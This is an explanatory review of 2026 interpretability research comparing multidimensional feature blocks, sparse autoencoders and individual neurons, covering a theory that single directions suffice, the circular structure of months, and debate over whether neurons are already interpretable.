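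Robot models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, so blocks can be tested on both kinds of input. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional blocks with SAEs trained on the same 52 million activations. Some blocks responded to both words and images. One was active on pictures of containers and on words for them, with different words in different parts of the block. The average stable rank was about 5.3 in 16-dimensional blocks, higher than in DINOv3.

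The researchers told the robot to pick up one object and edited as few units as possible to redirect it to another. They measured the effect on new scenes as a share of the effect of copying the activations from a run with the other instruction.

| Edited activation | Blocks edited | Effect with blocks | Atoms edited | Effect with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name in the instruction | 2.2 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
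| Patches of the camera image | 20.4 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| The position to reach for | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

In two cases, the edits needed fewer blocks than atoms, but each block has three coordinates, so the block edits changed more numbers. The researchers then edited the object's name while a robot carried out the whole task. The robot put the substituted object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials with blocks and 75.0% with SAE atoms.

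The SAE had its clearest advantage on image patches and the blocks had theirs on a noun, the opposite of what we would expect if blocks suited images and single directions suited words. However, the instructions were short and named everyday objects, so these results are weak evidence of how well blocks would work for the range of concepts in ordinary text.

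## The case that single directions are enough, late 2026

Blocks are worth their extra complexity only if networks have features that single directions can't describe. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that single directions may be enough. They predicted what SAEs of different sizes should find if the linear representation hypothesis is true, then compared the predictions with real SAEs. Other researchers returned that year to an even simpler kind of direction, the individual neuron.

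### A unique dictionary

The theory's postulate is a stricter form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the vector a model produces for a text $x$ is $f(x) = Az(x)$. The columns of the matrix $A$ are $M$ fixed directions, and $z(x)$ lists their strengths, which are never negative. At most $K$ of the strengths are nonzero for any text. Peng and colleagues call the features in this sum *atomic*, and an SAE's atoms are only estimates of these features.

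The strengths must also be recoverable from the vector. With more directions than dimensions this is impossible in general, so the postulate includes a condition on the directions. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

$$\lVert Av \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $K$ active features, gave the same vector. Their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries, and $A$ would turn it into zero, which the condition forbids.

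The condition also limits how similar two directions can be. If they overlap by $c$, then $\gamma$ can be at most $\sqrt{1-c}$. If every point on a curve had its own direction, neighbouring directions would be almost identical and no positive $\gamma$ would work. The theory therefore can't account for manifolds the way Olah's restatement does, by treating them as infinite collections of rays. Any curve has to come from a limited number of clearly different directions.

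Peng and colleagues proved that such a dictionary is essentially unique and checked the proofs by computer. Suppose another dictionary has $M'$ directions, meets the same kind of condition, and reproduces every vector exactly with at most $K'$ active directions. Then $K'$ is at least $K$. If $M' = M$ and $K' = K$, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their entries. If $M'$ is smaller than $M$, $K'$ is at least $2K$. With a million features and 50 active at a time, a dictionary with one direction fewer would need at least 100 active directions for some text.

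One example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person sees a tree without a sidewalk and needs two words to describe it, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would also have been two words, and more useful.

The example works because trees sometimes occur without sidewalks. The theorem needs a much stronger version of this assumption, called *richness*. For any $K$ features, some texts must contain all of them at once, and the features' strengths in those texts must vary so freely that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the combinations.

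### Which features a small dictionary finds

An SAE is almost certainly smaller than the full dictionary and sees only some kinds of text. The *recovery principle* describes what it should find anyway. Let $p_i$ be the share of training texts that contain feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features outside the $m$ most common. Feature $i$ is then guaranteed a place in an SAE with $m$ atoms if

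$$p_i \geq C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. One atom will point in nearly the same direction as the feature, and be active on nearly the same texts. Suppose $C$ is 10 and the average text contains 0.001 features from outside the top $m$. The theorem then covers every feature present in at least 1% of texts. As the SAE grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features, without losing the common ones.

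This requires the SAE to have the right number of active atoms and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. For any two features, each must also sometimes appear in the data without the other, and the strengths of the active features must cover the full range of combinations.

The guarantee is weak because the number of features it covers grows slowly with the dictionary size $m$. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1.6$, making the dictionary ten times as large increases that number only about 2.4 times. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the bound guarantees, so the bound is probably far from tight.

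Hierarchies violate the rule about features that always occur together, since a text about a dog is also a text about a pet. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children. Here the directions are no longer unique, because for any $\lambda \geq 0$

$$z_{\text{pet}}\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}} = (z_{\text{pet}} + \lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}} + z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}} - \lambda a_{\text{pet}}).$$

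Both sides describe the same vector with two features that are active on the same texts. The theorem therefore guarantees atoms with the right activity for the parent and both children, but it doesn't guarantee their directions.

### Three tests on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million vectors and raised the number of active atoms from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

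If larger SAEs keep the common features, atoms from a small SAE should reappear in all the larger ones. Two atoms counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching atoms by their activity instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Common atoms persisted more often than rare ones, as the theory predicts. The larger SAEs also had about as many broad atoms as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones, whereas with an ordinary clustering algorithm, all the clusters shrank as their number increased.

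This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that most atoms changed with the seed. They compared whole large dictionaries, including many rare atoms, while Peng and colleagues asked what happens to the atoms of a small one. The recovery principle allows the rare atoms to differ, and it fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable atoms are active less often than stable ones.

However, the threshold is too low to rule out tiling. Atoms that cover a circle evenly would count as persistent even though their positions are arbitrary, as in comparisons between seeds.

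SAEs trained on different data should also learn many of the same atoms. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text, and 26% to 59% of the directions matched between any two collections. For principal components, the figure was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. This is good evidence that SAE directions depend less on the data than principal components do, but PCA is a weak baseline because a small change in the data can freely rotate components that have nearly the same variance. Eight of the ten pairs of collections also shared at least one dataset.

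The most surprising prediction is that broad features lost to splitting will return in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested this on the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. At every level of these hierarchies, the average match between atoms and categories was best in the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 atoms. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the best Gemini atom for "starts with a".

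| Atoms in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the broad atom on most of those words. In the largest SAE, the broad atom reappeared alongside the narrow ones.

But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active atoms as the largest ones, so in this example the splitting came from too tight a sparsity limit rather than from dictionary size. That supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's explanation of bad atoms and makes the return of the parent less remarkable.

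The two embedding models also seem to share features. In their largest SAEs, about 11,000 pairs of atoms had activities with a correlation of at least 0.7 on the same texts. Examples of shared features, including some weaker matches, range from trade tariffs to milkvetch species. Peng and colleagues speculate that different models may use the same strengths $z$ and differ only in the directions that carry them. The 11,000 pairs cover about 8% of each dictionary, so this idea is far from established.

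### Splitting as molecules

Peng and colleagues explain why small SAEs find something other than true features by describing some atoms as *molecules*, fixed mixtures of several features. Suppose a text about a cat has the vector pet + cat and a text about a dog has the vector pet + dog, where pet, cat and dog are perpendicular directions.

If the SAE has one atom for this family, the best direction is proportional to 2 pet + cat + dog. This atom is active on both kinds of text, so it looks like a "pet" atom, but it can't distinguish cats from dogs. With two atoms, the SAE learns pet + cat and pet + dog. It reconstructs both vectors exactly, but no atom is active on all pets. With three atoms, it can learn pet, cat and dog separately, so one atom is again active on all pets.

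The third atom improves the reconstruction only if the strengths vary. If "pet" and "cat" always have equal strength, the molecule pet + cat already reconstructs them exactly with one active atom instead of two. Separate atoms reconstruct better when some texts are mostly about pets in general and others mostly about cats, because a fixed mixture can't fit both. The theorems' assumptions about strengths guarantee this variation.

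Molecules would also explain atoms with several meanings. One atom in the 4,096-atom Gemini SAE responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues rebuilt most of its direction from atoms in the largest SAE that each had a narrower meaning. The calculation assumes the largest SAE's atoms are true features, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

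In Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge atom points in a similar direction to the atoms for Alcatraz and the Presidio. If each of these atoms combines several features, including a shared San Francisco feature, they should become nearly perpendicular once the SAE has enough atoms and enough of them can be active at once. For 22 atoms related to words beginning with "a", the median overlap fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 atoms to 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active atoms, so either change could explain the drop.

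### Twelve separate months that form a circle

Peng and colleagues argue against the manifold view that correlated activity can produce curves even if the directions have no geometry of their own. They tested this on dates and colours. For dates, they used the 366 strings from "January 1" to "December 31" and twelve month-related atoms from the largest Gemini SAE. They ran PCA on the atoms' activity values, leaving out their directions. For colours, they did the same with eight atoms and 374 strongly coloured hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. In both cases, the activity values traced out a manifold, as the raw embeddings did.

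A small calculation shows how this works. Give each of the twelve months its own direction $a_j$, perpendicular to all the others. In a text about month $j$, that month's feature is active at strength 1 and its two neighbours at 0.5:

$$x_j = a_j + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{j-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{j+1}$$

The dot product of a month's vector is 1.5 with itself, 1 with the vector of a neighbouring month, 0.25 with that of a month two steps away, and 0 with the rest. These values depend only on the gap between the months, so the principal components are again waves around the calendar. The pair of waves with $n$ cycles a year has a variance proportional to $(1 + \cos(2\pi n/12))^2$ for $n$ from 1 to 5.

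| Times around the loop per year | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 32.1% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

The first two principal components therefore place the months on a perfect circle in calendar order and explain half the variance, compared with 18% if the months were unrelated. The next two components form a loop that goes around twice a year, so January and July fall at the same point.

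Researchers could also estimate June's vector closely from its neighbours, which should not work for unrelated directions. The average of the May and July vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with June's, even though no two of the underlying directions overlap.

The reply supports Prieto and colleagues' earlier point that a circle in a PCA plot, even one in the right order, doesn't show that the circle is the unit. But it doesn't show that single directions are the unit either. If the embedding contains a continuous loop and the SAE covers it with twelve overlapping atoms, the atoms' activity will also trace a loop, so both accounts predict what Peng and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues also chose the atoms by looking for ones that seemed relevant, and every date string contained the name of its month, so the atoms may mostly detect month names.

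The example of the months also violates the theory's assumptions. January and July are never active together, so the data aren't rich and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply. A dictionary with one direction for each month's whole vector $x_j$ is sparser, because it reproduces each month with one active direction instead of three. An SAE with a sparsity penalty would tend to learn these twelve directions, with neighbouring ones overlapping by 0.67, and so would recover points on the loop rather than the features that generated it.

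The same problem would arise with real curves. A position and a strength are only two numbers, so the strengths of three active atoms on the same curve can't vary independently. Richness is more plausible for whole texts than for single tokens because a text can mention both January and July, though a line can't be both 20 and 60 characters long.

That example points to another limit. Text embeddings summarise meaning so that a search system can compare documents, so they are unlikely to contain the running counts and partial sums for which researchers have the best evidence that models compute with curves. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

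### Observations that would separate the accounts

Quantities without natural divisions, such as hue or the direction of light, would be a better test than months. If single directions are basic, SAEs trained with different seeds should divide the range at the same places, and larger SAEs should eventually stop dividing it further. If the curve is basic, the atoms should span the same subspace each time but divide it at different places. The similarity threshold for matching atoms would have to be much stricter than 0.7, because even if two SAEs each place only twelve evenly spaced atoms on a circle, and one set is shifted by half the spacing, each atom still has a counterpart with a similarity of 0.97.

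If the atoms for neighbouring hues became perpendicular in a large SAE with enough active atoms, while their activity still traced a loop, that would support Peng and colleagues' view. Persistent overlap would be harder to interpret, because the months example shows that perpendicular features can produce overlapping atoms when their strengths depend on each other.

Researchers could also force combinations of features that a curve doesn't allow. If the months have separate directions, activating January and July together should make a model treat both as present. If later layers read only a position in the plane of the circle, the two should cancel out and the month should be lost. Researchers could also switch off the half-active February and December features in a text about January. If the features are separate, January itself should stay intact. Either result would have to hold across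 several layers, since a model may read a concept as a position in one layer and as separate values in another.

### Neurons as ready-made directions

Researchers learn SAE atoms, which are directions, after a transformer is trained, but the transformer already has some built in. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. The neurons' axes are a natural place to look for meaning because, unlike the residual stream, the neurons can't be rotated without changing the model, since the non-linear step treats each one separately.

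Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged this for Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour, in this case choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do".

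To score a circuit $C$, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If $m$ is the difference between the raw scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1. In a second measure, called completeness, they averaged the circuit itself and kept everything else, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

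Earlier comparisons had used the output of the multilayer perceptron, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap to SAEs. It freezes the non-linear parts of the model at their current values, so it needs only one backward pass. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that handle single steps of a longer inference, such as identifying a city's state before naming that state's capital. Steering these neurons changed the answer.

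This removes one argument for SAEs, and using neurons directly avoids reconstruction error. But a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable, and subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with two possible answers.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, estimating that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and its negative activity, which Cammarata counted separately. About 7% of poles had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These estimates, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, come from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B.

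The essay reinterprets a famous neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and to cars. Cammarata had helped present it in 2020 as a mixture of unrelated concepts, and now argues that it detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car can share. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. A revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

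Cammarata calls the general pattern *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one concept and then comes to respond to related ones. One language neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", although the last phrase doesn't contain "iy". Another responds to "pr" and to scrambled-looking web addresses that, once decoded, contain words with "pr". On this view, many neurons look like arbitrary mixtures only because people haven't found what connects the things they respond to.

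The size of the improvement over earlier work is hard to judge. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The sampling error is only about four percentage points. The estimate depends far more on how "one main meaning" is defined. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% is not directly comparable with the 90% for Qwen.

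Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection to the definition has force because anyone free to add offshoots can construct a plausible description of many neurons. The best answer would be to show that the descriptions predict a neuron's activity on new inputs, as the V shape did for pool tables and bullet trains. Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete description. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active.

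In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. On its own, this finding is also what superposition would predict. If a neuron carries two unrelated concepts that each appear in 1% of tokens, both appear in only 0.5% of the tokens on which the neuron is active, so it would nearly always contribute one concept at a time even though it has two meanings.

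Even neurons with a single clear meaning don't rule out curves. Each curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 is easy to interpret, but together they cover a loop of orientations. In the same year as Cammarata's essay, Goodfire called the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", citing cases including a genomic model that places the tree of life on a manifold. Cammarata doesn't expect every important concept to have its own neuron. Cammarata calls "deception" a useful starting point, but suggests that deceptive behaviour will turn out to have several building blocks, which researchers would have to find by studying the mechanism.
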